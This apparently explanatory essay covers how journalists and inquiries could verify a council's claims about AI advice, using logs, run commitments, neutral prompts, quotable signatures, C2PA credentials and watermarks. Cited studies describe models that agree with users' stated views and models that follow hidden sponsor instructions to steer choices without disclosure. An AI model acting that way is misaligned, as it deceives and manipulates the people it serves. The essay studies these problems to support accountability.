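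An outside auditor could run the gateway instead, or receive a copy of each exchange directly from it. The auditor has to see each exchange as it happens. If the council's software writes the log and sends the auditor only the log's root hashes, the auditor can detect later changes to the log but can't detect an answer that the software never logged.

Numbering the exchanges makes gaps easier to spot. Suppose the provider numbers every exchange in the council's account, and the bridge answer is number 1,047. If the council discloses numbers 1,040 to 1,050 except 1,043 to 1,046, the journalist can ask about the missing four. They may be other attempts at the bridge question, or letters containing residents' private details.

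*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines numbered entries with chained batches, so deleting a whole batch leaves a visible gap. It explicitly doesn't guarantee completeness, because an event that never reaches the recorder never gets a number. The council's own software therefore shouldn't assign the numbers, because it could drop exchanges before numbering the rest, which would leave no gap.

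### Private accounts and other tools

A second writer can record only the exchanges that reach it. Dai and colleagues could guarantee that every exchange did in their 84-run test, because they put the agents on a closed network whose only exit was the logging program. A council could block chatbot websites on its own computers, but not on the leader's phone. It might also miss an AI feature inside a supplier's software, or a consultant who asks a model on the council's behalf. Zhao notes that an auditor can't rule out actions that bypass every recorded path.

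Shared accounts also make it hard to tell whether a log is complete. In one of Zhao's invented examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails, while the mail server shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, its entry may have been lost from the log, or a person may have used the account. The server's record proves that the email exists but not who sent it. Separate accounts for staff and software would settle many such cases.

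How much this matters depends on the claim. A leader who says the AI recommended keeping the bridge open needs only one log entry to support the statement. If the answer came from a private account, there will be no entry, and the audience can reject the report. Certificate Transparency uses similar pressure, since its designers expected browsers to reject unlogged certificates, which gives website owners a strong reason to have theirs logged.

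The council would find it much harder to prove that no AI ever advised a lorry ban. A single log entry could disprove this denial, but a log can confirm it only if it covers every tool that anyone at the council used. Likewise, a log of the German digital ministry's systems could show whether Karsten Wildberger had used a chatbot on them, but not whether he had used one on a private phone. People can also try out versions of a question privately and put only the final one through the official system.

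### Keeping a log private

A complete log of a council's AI use would contain residents' names, draft policies and officials' half-formed ideas. If staff thought anyone might read it, some would probably move their awkward questions to private accounts, which would make the log less complete.

Storing hashes instead of text avoids much of this. The council keeps the text, and a journalist who later receives it can check it against the log. But the text has to survive, because a hash can't be turned back into words. Mixing in a random value before hashing, as AEX does, protects short questions from guessing, but it also gives identical questions different hashes. A verifier could then no longer count repeated questions from the hashes alone, so the second writer would have to record separately how often the question was repeated.

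Even a public log of hashes reveals when entries were made, and perhaps who made them. Certificate Transparency logs can reveal the names of websites that their owners had not advertised. A user who requests a proof from such a log also reveals to its operator which site they visited. Xing and colleagues consider public auditing a poor fit for private conversations. In their system, a user's own devices compare signed roots over encrypted connections.

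Sealed storage gives the operator more control over what an auditor can read. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's text with its own key and store the encrypted text outside the log. An auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can be given only those three keys. However, the keys for each batch come from a single batch key, so if a court orders the operator to surrender it, every entry in the batch becomes readable. The system adds a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Publishing a hash for every 100 events on a public blockchain would cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, so money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

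Zhao recommends that a second writer keep only the information needed to check the claim, with limits on who can see it and for how long. To check whether the leader asked about the bridge more than once, an auditor might need only the account, the number and time of each exchange, and a label linking repeated questions. The answers could stay sealed until someone had a good reason to open them.

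Deletion is hard to reconcile with a record meant to be permanent. If a resident asks the council to erase personal details, removing the whole entry would break the chain. The council could instead delete the text, or destroy the key that decrypts it, and leave the hash in place. Xing and colleagues' system marks a conversation as deleted but keeps a cryptographic trace of its earlier state. Crosby and Wallach designed a log that can delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it removed no others.

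The council could also use the same methods to dispose of inconvenient advice, unless it had a legal duty to keep the advice. If the council erased the bridge answer but left its hash, an inquiry could establish that an entry had existed but couldn't recover the lorry ban from the hash. If the provider or a member of staff had kept an exact copy of the entry, including any random value, the inquiry could use the hash to prove that the copy was genuine.

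## Can a genuine answer still be misreported?

Even if the provider signed the bridge answer, the date is right and the log is intact, the council leader can mislead the public without changing a word. The leader can ask a loaded question, ask several times and report only the most favorable answer, or quote one sentence out of four. The leader can also paraphrase the answer, and the signature doesn't cover a paraphrase.

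### Picking the best of 20 runs

A leader can get even rare advice from the model by asking repeatedly. If only one run in ten produces advice to keep the bridge open to all traffic, a leader who asks 20 times has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one complete, signed and correctly dated answer with that advice.

A similar trick in science is p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it produces the wanted result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, describe the case of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, which reported that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the lab had often reanalysed its data and reported it selectively, and journals retracted 18 of its papers. The trick is much quicker with a language model. *Prompt-Hacking* (2025) coins the term "PARKing"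 ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes") for rewording a prompt until the model produces the desired conclusion.

One remedy is for the council to commit to a number of runs before it asks the model. It could do this by giving an outsider its prompt, the name of the model, the number of runs and a rule for sorting the answers into "open", "closed" and "unclear". If the council commits to one run and has to report the result, the leader's chance of getting the rare answer falls to 10%, however often they rehearsed with the same prompt. The commitment should also cover unusable answers, because otherwise the leader could discard unwelcome ones as badly formatted. For example, the template from Thomas and colleagues suggests rerunning an invalid answer once with identical settings.

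Rehearsing can still help the leader find a wording that often produces the wanted answer. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose committing to a prompt and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards, which nobody outside its developer could have rehearsed on. They tested this on 20 models, using 11 combinations of prompts and settings and two tasks whose correct result was known. In one task, models judged whether AI had written 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In 17 of the 23 cases where a combination produced a false result on one model, it did not produce one on the next model. In the other task, which compared people's food diaries, the same was true in 32 of 44 cases.

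Some of those failures probably occurred because the original results were lucky. In the food task, a false result meant reaching 53% when the true figure was 50%. With 100 diaries, chance alone would produce at least 53% about 31% of the time, so a lucky result would fail to repeat about 69% of the time. This doesn't weaken the case for the method much, because it should filter out lucky results too. The wait is a bigger problem, since someone who made a commitment on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model. A government could wait that long for advice on pension reform, but a council with lorries crossing a cracked bridge could not.

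An outsider also needs to check that the council made no extra runs. They could count the runs on the official account using numbered log entries kept by a second writer, but this would not cover runs on the leader's phone.

The council could also report the whole spread of answers, as Judge Newsom did in *United States v. Deleon* (2024), an American case about whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom's concurring opinion recounts that he asked Claude twice what the phrase ordinarily means and was surprised to get slightly different answers. He then put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each and printed all 30 answers in an appendix. He opened a new chat each time because he suspected that the first exchange with Claude had influenced the second. The answers varied in length and in their examples but agreed that restraint involves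 physical force or some device. Readers can check this in the appendix, though they still have to trust that Newsom left no answers out.

If the model recommended keeping the bridge open to all traffic in two of the council's 20 runs, the council could report "2 out of 20". This count gives only a rough estimate, since the model's true rate might be anywhere from about 3% to 30%, but reporting it would stop the public from mistaking a rare answer for the model's usual advice.

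Another remedy is to keep the leader from choosing the seed, the number that determines the model's random draws. Otherwise the leader can try 20 seeds and publish the one that produced the answer they wanted, and that answer will look reproducible even if the model rarely gives it.

*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) addresses a similar problem in audits, where a company that can retry might search for a set of checks that suits it. The company has to seal its records before the auditor supplies a fresh random number, or before both sides take one from a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers on a schedule. The council could lodge its prompt with an outsider at 11 o'clock and use the beacon's noon number as the seed. The prompt has to be lodged first because a leader who already knew the number could change a comma and try again, and 20 such trivial edits would bring back roughly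 the same 88% chance.

Not every service lets users set a seed. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), a study of removing personal details from medical notes, found no seed setting in one of Amazon's interfaces, and its results varied between runs even with random sampling turned off. Even with a fixed seed, differences between machines can change an answer. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these differences hardly affect words with a probability close to 0 or 1 but matter a lot between 0.2 and 0.8. In the earlier example, "open" had a probability of 0.7 and "closed" 0.2, so the main choice about the bridge would be among the least stable. An auditor could instead use the replay method of Karvonen and colleagues, which tolerates small differences. They haven't tested it with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts words to speed up a larger one.

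### Asking a loaded question

Rewording a question can change the answer more than repeating it does. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, careers and law. They gave each scenario four probabilities of success and worded each probability in different ways. For example, one prompt might mention an 80% chance of success and another the equivalent 20% chance of not succeeding. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

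The answer differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. Only 0.63% were direct reversals between yes and no. Most often, the answer was uncertain when the prompt mentioned success and no when it mentioned failure. In a follow-up test with three of the models, repeating the same wording changed the answer in 7% of comparisons, while switching wordings changed it in 34%.

The council could tell the model either that the crack has an 80% chance of staying as it is until Friday or that it has a 20% chance of growing by then. Both statements would be true, but a leader who hoped to avoid a clear "close it" would choose the first.

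Stating a preference can also change a model's answer. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, asked 106 models about 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers, and told them to reply only yes or no. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better name, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. The table shows how often the models agreed when Parikh asked the question in three ways, each with two endings that hint at the user's view.

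| Form of the question | Plain question | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Adding "right?" to a question tends to reduce agreement, while sounding unsure increases it. The first column shows a bigger problem for anyone trying to write a neutral question, because three reasonable versions got agreement rates from 31% to 71%. Parikh asked about both options in every pair, so an average of 71% means the models approved both options at least 42% of the time. A leader who asks "Should we keep the bridge open?" might get a yes, and so might an opponent who asks "Should we close it?" But Parikh chose decisions in which either option was defensible, so wording may matter less if the evidence about a bridge points clearly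 one way.

The slant may also be in the system prompt, where even the leader can't see it. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to tell ten downloadable models that they worked for a travel site with airline sponsors. A user then asked for help getting to Mumbai. The models could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or an unsponsored one on a similar schedule for $500 to $700. They recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of 1,000 trials, and the rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%.

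The answers often gave no hint of the instruction. In another test, the user had already asked to book the cheaper airline. The models brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those they didn't clearly disclose the sponsorship.

People are poor at noticing this kind of influence. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book. Of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote certain books, 61.2% chose one of them, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search engine. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, people detected the promotion with less than 10% accuracy. A supplier of council software probably isn't promoting products, but it might include an instruction such as "put traffic flow first" for ordinary reasons, and staff would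 be unlikely to notice its effect on the bridge advice.

Publishing the full prompt would let others look for all these slants, but it has to be the exact text, including the system prompt, attached documents and settings. Even a date can matter. *Dating the Model* (2026) examines system prompts that contain a hidden current date, and reports that outputs were identical across runs once the date stayed the same. A description of the prompt is a poor substitute. When Maier and colleagues rebuilt an earlier experiment from its published description, they found three unstated details that each shifted a result by tens of percentage points.

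The council can publish its own instructions but may not be able to publish the provider's. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) notes that most providers keep their system prompts confidential and can change them at short notice. Some companies publish theirs, and some jurisdictions have begun to require or encourage disclosure in specific settings. For an inquiry, the version in force when the bridge question was asked would matter more than the current one.

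Neutral templates would stop the leader from choosing the wording. A template for the bridge might read: "A council must choose between closing a road bridge, closing it to lorries only and keeping it fully open. The crack has a 20% chance of growing by Friday and an 80% chance of not growing. Compare the options in a table, then recommend one."

Experiments support several parts of this wording. When Zhang and colleagues gave both probabilities in every prompt, the share of answers that changed fell from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as for simple repetition. Telling the model to base its advice on the underlying probabilities only lowered the share to 22.8%. In the flight experiment, first asking for a neutral comparison table cut recommendations of the expensive flight from 46.9% to 1.0%. The template also avoids "I think". *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2025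 finding by Wang and colleagues that first-person opinions sway models more than third-person ones.

Parikh's plain questions suggest that a template can still favour one side, so someone other than the leader should write it before a dispute begins, and the council should use it for every bridge. Zhang and colleagues point out that advice can also be consistent but wrong.

The council could also let an opponent ask the model the question again. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 11 models supported whichever side the user took in 48% of moral conflicts. A leader who publishes one exchange hides this tendency, and an opposition councillor could expose it by giving the model the same facts from the other side. If the leader's prompt produces "keep it open" in eight runs out of ten and the councillor's prompt produces it in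 two, the public learns that the advice depends heavily on who is asking. The councillor would need to follow the same rules on publishing prompts and counting runs, because opponents can select answers too.

Similar advice for both sides would be reassuring, but the model could still be biased. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) separately measures how much a model's advice shifts with the user's stated view and with the model's own position. A model with a strong enough position of its own could give both councillors the same one-sided advice. A hidden instruction could have the same effect, so the opponent should also try another model.

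### Quoting one sentence out of four

An ordinary signature covers the whole answer, so a leader has to show all of it to prove that a quotation is genuine. With a quotable signature, the leader can show only the quotation. Anyone who holds the signed text can extract a quotation and a valid signature for it, without having the signer's secret key or contacting the signer. Boyar, Erfurth and colleagues (2022) developed such a scheme for news articles in *Quotable Signatures for Authenticating Shared Quotes*, so that readers on social media could check where a quotation came from.

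The scheme uses a hash tree, like the logs in the previous section, but the entries are pieces of a single text. For the bridge answer, the provider hashes each of the four sentences to get H1 to H4, then computes:

- H12 = hash(H1, H2)
- H34 = hash(H3, H4)
- root = hash(H12, H34)

The provider signs only the root. To quote "Keep the bridge open to cars for now", the leader sends the journalist that sentence, H2, H34 and the signature on the root. The signature for the quotation also records that the original had four sentences and that this was the first. The journalist's software computes the root from the sentence and the two hashes, as it would for a log entry, and checks the provider's signature on it. It can then display "sentence 1 of 4, three sentences missing". The provider should sign the number of sentences along with the root, so that nobody can misstate it.

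This takes little computation and adds little data. Signing four sentences takes seven hashes and one ordinary signature. If the provider treats every word as a separate piece, a continuous quotation from a 1,000-word answer needs at most 18 extra hashes, or 576 bytes at 32 bytes each.

The size of the pieces affects what people can do with them. If each sentence is one piece, the leader can't cut the first one down to "Keep the bridge open" and drop the limit to cars. If each word is one piece, the leader can quote words 1 to 5 and 10 to 11 of the genuine answer:

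"Keep the bridge open to … lorries today."

The signature on this quotation would be valid. Removing "not" would reverse the last sentence just as easily, leaving "I have seen the load calculations". Boyar and colleagues suggest that signers could forbid quotations that have gaps or that use only part of a sentence containing a word such as "not" or "never". For an AI's advice, quoting whole sentences seems safer.

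Redactable signatures are an older, related scheme. *A t-out-of-n Redactable Signature Scheme* (2022) traces the idea to Steinfeld, Bull and Zheng, who called it a content extraction signature. Someone can remove parts of a signed document without revealing what was removed, and the signature on the rest stays valid. This would suit a council that had to remove a resident's name from an answer. But Boyar and colleagues point out that the usual privacy rules for these signatures also prevent readers from seeing whether a quotation is continuous. With the strictest versions, the leader could present the first sentence as the whole answer. A provider could offer redaction for personal details and quotable signatures for everything else.

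In Xing and colleagues' system, by contrast, the provider and the user both sign each shared excerpt of a conversation, so the provider has to take part every time someone shares one.

H2 and H34 show that the leader left out some sentences, but not what those sentences were. They could be a lorry ban, a condition and a warning, or three pleasantries such as "I hope this helps". The journalist could test a guess such as "Ban lorries today." by hashing it and comparing the result with H2, but the guess would have to be exact. The third and fourth sentences share one hash, so the journalist would have to guess both at once.

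Nearly every quotation from a long answer will have gaps, and readers may learn to ignore them. Boyar and colleagues built a prototype but left experiments on readers to future work. No major AI provider appears to offer even ordinary signatures, so quotable signatures are some way off. If providers adopt them, their main use will be to prompt journalists to ask for the omitted text.

### Putting the answer into other words

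A signature can't verify a paraphrase. If the leader says, "The AI was comfortable with traffic using the bridge while we monitor the crack," the journalist has no exact quotation to check against the signature. Someone has to read the original and judge whether the summary is faithful.

People often miss errors when they check a summary against its source. Researchers call a summary faithful only if the source supports every sentence. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful overall. Five language models then checked each summary sentence by sentence. Depending on the collection, 2% to 40% of the summaries labelled faithful contained at least one sentence that all five models flagged as unsupported. A human reviewer checked a sample of 78 flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were errors.

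The researchers' explanation is that people tend to pass a summary if most of it is right. On two of the collections, the human labels followed the average of the sentence scores more closely than they followed the strict rule, whichever model did the scoring. The evidence from the other two was weaker. If people generally judge summaries this way, a briefing with three accurate sentences about the bridge and one invented sentence would have a good chance of passing.

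The models weren't reliable judges either. Their verdicts differed from a human reviewer's on 10% to 28.6% of sentences, depending on the model and the collection. If these errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong verdict on a four-sentence summary would be between 34% and 74%. All five were fairly small, downloadable models, so the leading models of late 2026 may well do better. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which tested automatic checks on short hotel descriptions, found that some model judges reported too many errors and others too few. Scores from the best automatic methods correlated at 0.67 with human ratings, accounting for less than half of the variation.

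The council's staff might also ask a model to write the summary. *Faithful by Design* (2026) had one person rate 51 model-written summaries of clinical trials from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). The average was 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims and 2.29 for factual accuracy. These ratings come from one reviewer and one medical task, so they can't establish a general error rate, but they suggest that a second model could add claims the first never made.

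Even a perfect checker would miss some misleading summaries, because it only tests whether the source supports what the summary says. "The AI said cars can keep using the bridge for now" would pass despite leaving out the lorry ban, the condition about Friday and the missing load calculations. To catch such omissions, a checker would also have to decide which ones matter, and a haulage firm and a resident who lives under the bridge might disagree about that.

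The council should therefore attach the signed original to every summary. Readers could then compare the two without trusting the council's choice of words or an automatic score. The bridge answer is short enough to fit below the summary in a press release. For a spoken statement, the council could give the address of a page with the original. Longer answers may contain personal details, and a redactable signature would let the council remove them while leaving the gaps visible.

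Most people won't read a ten-page original, but the method needs only one reporter or opposition councillor to read as far as the second sentence and ask the leader why lorries are still crossing the bridge.

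## Do content credentials work for text?

A council that publishes the bridge answer in a PDF briefing may want readers to know where the file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. A content credential, which is signed information about a file's origin and edits, can show both. It is attached under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, OpenAI, Nikon and the Associated Press, according to a Washington Post report reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The standard, whose usual example is a photograph, first appeared in December 2021 and added support for plain text about four years later.

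### A briefing with a credential

In version 2.3 of the standard, C2PA (2026) calls the basic unit a manifest. A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, and a claim, which lists those assertions. It also contains a digital signature on the claim, which protects the assertions too.

One assertion holds a hash of the file, known as a hard binding. The manifest usually sits inside the file, and adding it would change the file's hash, so the software leaves the bytes reserved for the manifest out of the hash. In one of C2PA's examples, it leaves out 4,213 bytes.

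Suppose an officer pastes the four sentences about the bridge into a briefing and exports it from software that supports credentials. According to C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026), a manifest can also record which model produced the content, which paragraphs AI affected, how much human oversight there was, and even the prompt. The briefing's assertions might look like this:

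| Assertion | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Created on Tuesday with the council's document software |
| Hard binding | Hash of the PDF, without the manifest |
| AI disclosure | A named model wrote paragraph 3, and an officer reviewed it |
| Ingredient | The prompt about the bridge |

A manager then cuts paragraph 3 down to its first sentence. The editing software adds a second manifest, which records the edit and lists the earlier version as an ingredient. The first manifest stays in the file, but readers can check only the newest hash because they don't have the earlier version. A journalist could learn that someone had edited the briefing, but not that the edit had removed a lorry ban. If the officer later leaked the first version, its hash would match the one in the first manifest, confirming that the manager had started from that file.

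The software can also redact an assertion from an earlier manifest, for example to remove the officer's name. The new claim must list the redacted assertion, whose label still shows what type of information was removed.

To check the briefing, the journalist's software does the following:

1. It verifies the signature on the newest claim.
2. It checks that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trust list. C2PA (2025) uses X.509 certificates, the type that websites use.
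3. It uses a trusted timestamp to check that the certificate was valid, and that nobody had revoked it, when the signer used it.
4. It checks the assertions and ingredients, and compares the hash with the file.

A file can pass the first and last steps even if its signer isn't on the list. A checking tool from Encypher, which sells credential services for text, therefore reports the file's integrity and the signer's trustworthiness separately.

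Since January 2024, C2PA's default trust list has covered certificates for hardware and software, not for people and organisations. A valid credential on the briefing might therefore identify the program that exported it but not the council, which is the party the journalist cares about.

Creating such a briefing is also harder than checking one. The C2PA standard covers PDFs, Word files and plain text, but a council would need software other than C2PA's official library to sign a briefing in these formats. As of June 2026, the library's *Asset handler architecture guide* listed support for reading credentials in PDFs but not for adding them, and it did not list Word files or plain text.

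### Invisible characters in plain text

Unlike a PDF, an email or chat message has no hidden place to store a manifest. C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3, dated January 2026, and announced it in February (C2PA, 2026). Version 2.4 offers three methods. Web pages can carry the manifest, or a link to it, in their code. Files such as source code can carry it in a comment. For all other text, the software appends the manifest in invisible characters. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports these methods in four programming languages.

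These characters are variation selectors. Unicode, the system that gives every character a number, includes them so that software can choose between versions of the character before them, such as a plain or colourful heart. There are 256 variation selectors, and a byte has 256 possible values, so one selector can represent each byte of the manifest. The bridge answer has 154 visible characters, counting spaces, and a manifest the size of the one in C2PA's example would add more than 4,200 invisible characters after it.

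The hash covers only the visible text. The checking software first removes the invisible part, as described in the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library. It then converts the remaining characters to a standard form, because programs may store "é" as one character or as an "e" plus an accent. Changing a word would still make the check fail.

According to Encypher, which says it wrote C2PA's text specification, the invisible characters survive copying and pasting. That helps if a staff member copies the whole answer. But the manifest comes at the end, so someone who copies only "Keep the bridge open to cars for now" gets ordinary unsigned text. If they copy only the last sentence and the invisible characters after it, the hash won't match.

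Some people who work on Unicode also object to the scheme. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, write that it uses valid characters in a way that breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. Unicode has abandoned several earlier attempts to put extra information into invisible characters, which can interfere with searching and displaying text. Constable and Hadley concede that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems, but question whether plain text should carry such data at all. C2PA reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible.

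AI companies have begun to use credentials, though mostly for files. Mistral, a French AI company, now attaches signed C2PA data to the file types that support it (Williams, 2026, *Mistral adds invisible watermarking and signed C2PA metadata*). Marking is on by default in its Vibe app but off by default for customers who connect their own software to its models, so a council that built its own tool would have to request it. Microsoft (2026) marks AI-generated text and files in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Office with watermarks, C2PA credentials and a provenance marker. For text, OpenAI chose watermarks, which work through the wording itself (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, October 2026).

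### How credentials get lost

A PDF's credential is attached to the file, not to its text. If the leader reads the bridge answer aloud, retypes it, prints it, photographs the screen or pastes the text into an email, the new version has no credential from the original. Software that doesn't support credentials may also discard them when it saves a new copy, or leave an old manifest that no longer matches the file.

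Social media platforms have a poor record of labeling even AI-generated pictures. For *Tech platforms fail to label AI content* (2025), the news outlet Indicator published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. In March 2026, it repeated the exercise by posting more than 200 images and videos, made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI, on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the results as inconsistent and often underwhelming, with LinkedIn and Pinterest doing best.

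A missing label doesn't prove that the platform deleted the credential, since it may have received the information and ignored it. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news media standards body IPTC, gives an example from the March test. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, apparently because they weren't reading the field that Meta uses. The audits don't measure how often documents or pasted text lose their credentials, but they do show that a signal can fail to reach readers even after the company that made the content has attached it.

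Most text still has no credential, so the lack of one is very weak evidence that a briefing misquotes the AI. Suppose a journalist thinks it equally likely that a briefing quotes the AI honestly or that the council invented the quotation. If 2% of honest briefings carry a credential from the AI's provider and no invented ones do, finding none lowers the probability of honesty only from 50% to 49.5%. If 98% of honest briefings carried one, the probability would fall to about 2%. In February C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of its standard, but that figure doesn't show how many documents carry credentials.

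### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid credential shows that the briefing hasn't changed since the council signed it. The briefing could still misquote the model, and the manifest could still give the wrong model or prompt. C2PA's principles limit the check to whether the information about a file's origin belongs to the file, has the right form and is free from tampering. They rule out judging whether that information is good or bad.

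Readers may take a credential to mean more than this. Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026), in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries*, showed people six previews of news articles, with or without labels about the image's origin. The labels made the images seem more credible and increased trust in the news source. The experiment didn't test quotations from AI, but a credential could plausibly increase trust in a council in the same way, even if its briefing leaves out the lorry ban.

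A signature can also come from a signer whose system has failed. On 27 August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera attach C2PA credentials to photographs. The photographer Adam Horshack then found a flaw that allowed false images to receive genuine Nikon signatures. Nikon confirmed a problem on 4 September and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It later said it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, as reported in Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise's *Photo news* found that other verification websites still accepted the false images.

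An inquiry should be able to verify an honest briefing years later, so C2PA allows software to accept a signature made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired. But after a failure like Nikon's, the software also has to reject signatures made before the certificate was revoked. C2PA lets issuers revoke a certificate for signatures made in a certain period, but this helps only if the software checks for revocations. Encypher's tool works offline by default, using a copy of the trust lists from August 2026, and doesn't contact issuers to check for revoked certificates. That keeps checks private and repeatable, but the tool could miss a recent revocation.

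*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a summary of a technical study of C2PA, recommends against relying on the standard yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. A dispute over what an AI told a public body could involve both journalism and legal evidence. A journalist can still use a credential as a lead, but should ask for the provider's record before treating it as proof.

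### Finding a lost credential

Software can sometimes recover a credential that has been separated from its text. The signer stores a copy of the manifest in a searchable database, which C2PA calls a manifest repository and recommends for formats that can't hold a manifest themselves. The journalist's software then searches the repository using a value taken from the text. A hash works only if the text is unchanged, so C2PA also allows watermarks and fingerprints that stay similar when the text changes slightly.

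The software library *c2pa text binding* includes one such fingerprint. It reduces a text's structure to 256 bits, using features that include sentence lengths, punctuation and the pattern of small words such as "the" and "if". Two texts match if at most 24 of those bits (about 9%) differ. Replacing words with synonyms should leave the structure mostly intact. The 28-word bridge advice has very little structure, though, so the fingerprint should work better for a ten-page report.

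A tolerant fingerprint can't reveal an alteration by itself. "Ban lorries today" and "Ban lorries soon" have the same structure, so both should lead to the same record. The journalist would notice the change only by comparing the council's wording with the stored original, and a manifest that holds only a hash wouldn't include the original.

Providers could offer a similar search of their own records, using Finlayson and colleagues' idea of a database of everything a provider's models have produced. A journalist would submit the council's quotation, and the provider would look for a matching answer. This would require neither a credential nor the council's cooperation. It could expose an invented answer if the provider's records were complete and the journalist knew which provider to ask.

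Such a search would reduce privacy, because the provider would have to keep the text or a fingerprint of every answer, including those in conversations that users had deleted. Anyone with a copy of a letter could find out whether its writer had used AI. Journalists would also have to show the provider what they were investigating. The random values that protect ordinary hashes from guessing wouldn't help, because they would prevent the near matches that make the search useful.

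A yes or no from the provider would disclose less than the stored answer, but it wouldn't show that "today" had been changed to "soon". To show that, the provider would have to reveal a private conversation, which it could do only with the account holder's consent or under a court order. A council that had quoted the AI in public would find it awkward to refuse consent.

Credentials can also expose people. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS. A filmmaker wants to send reporters footage of corporate wrongdoing anonymously, but her editing software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country during setup. The officer who leaks the uncut bridge briefing might face the same danger, so a council should keep staff names out of its credentials unless readers need them.

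### Where credentials are worth using

How much a credential proves about the AI's answer depends on who signed the credential. If the provider delivers the answer as a signed file, the council can publish that file or include it as an ingredient in its own briefing. If only the council signs, the credential can show whether the council's account was changed after signing, but not whether it matches what the AI said.

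| Misreport | Signed by the council | Signed by the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Not caught | Caught if readers expect a credential |
| Alteration | Only changes made after signing | Caught |
| Omission | Only cuts made after signing | Caught if the council shows the whole file |
| Selection among repeated runs | Not caught | Not caught |
| Slanted question | Visible if the council recorded the real prompt | Visible if the provider recorded the full prompt |
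| Substituted model | Not caught | Not caught, but the provider is on record |
| False denial | The council can't easily disown its briefing | The provider can't easily disown its answer |

Credentials suit finished documents that an organisation publishes on its own website and people download whole, such as press releases, inspection reports and formal briefings. In October 2026 the British government announced a trial of credentials on some of its own content (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*, 2026). For a council, the main benefit would be protection against other people's forgeries. If someone circulated a fake briefing in which the AI said the bridge was safe for lorries, the council could point to the signed original.

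Content credentials are much less useful for emails, chat messages and short quotations, because people constantly copy, trim and retype such text. A council that wants to support one quoted sentence would do better to link to a page with the provider's signed answer, or to a share link if the provider doesn't sign answers.

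## What can a watermark in the wording show?

A watermark is a statistical pattern that the provider places in the model's choice of words. Unlike the file's content credential, it stays with the bridge advice when someone pastes the text into an email. A detector with the right key can look for the pattern in a pasted quotation, a retyped memo or a printed page, which would help a journalist who has only the council's wording. But a watermark shows only that a model probably helped to produce a text, and it can remain after someone has reversed the advice.

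### Counting green words

The simplest method to follow is the green list from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 2023). It was the starting point for much later work, though the large providers now use other methods. The model's software does the following for each token:

1. It hashes the previous token together with a secret key, which gives a seed for random numbers.
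2. It uses those numbers to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green share is called γ, so if γ is 0.25, a quarter of all tokens are green.
3. It adds a fixed amount, δ, to the model's score for every green token.
4. It draws the next token as usual, then makes a new split for the one after.

Green lists can influence the advice as well as mark it. After "Keep the bridge", the model gave "open" a probability of 70% and "closed" 20%. If "closed" is green, all the other candidates are red, and δ is 1, the watermark adds 1 to the score for "closed". This multiplies the word's weight by about 2.72, so "closed" rises to 40% and "open" falls to 52%. With a different key, the same method might favour "open".

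The detector doesn't need the model. As *WaterJudge* (2024) explains, it needs only the hashing function and the rule for cutting text into tokens. It recreates each split, counts the green tokens and computes:

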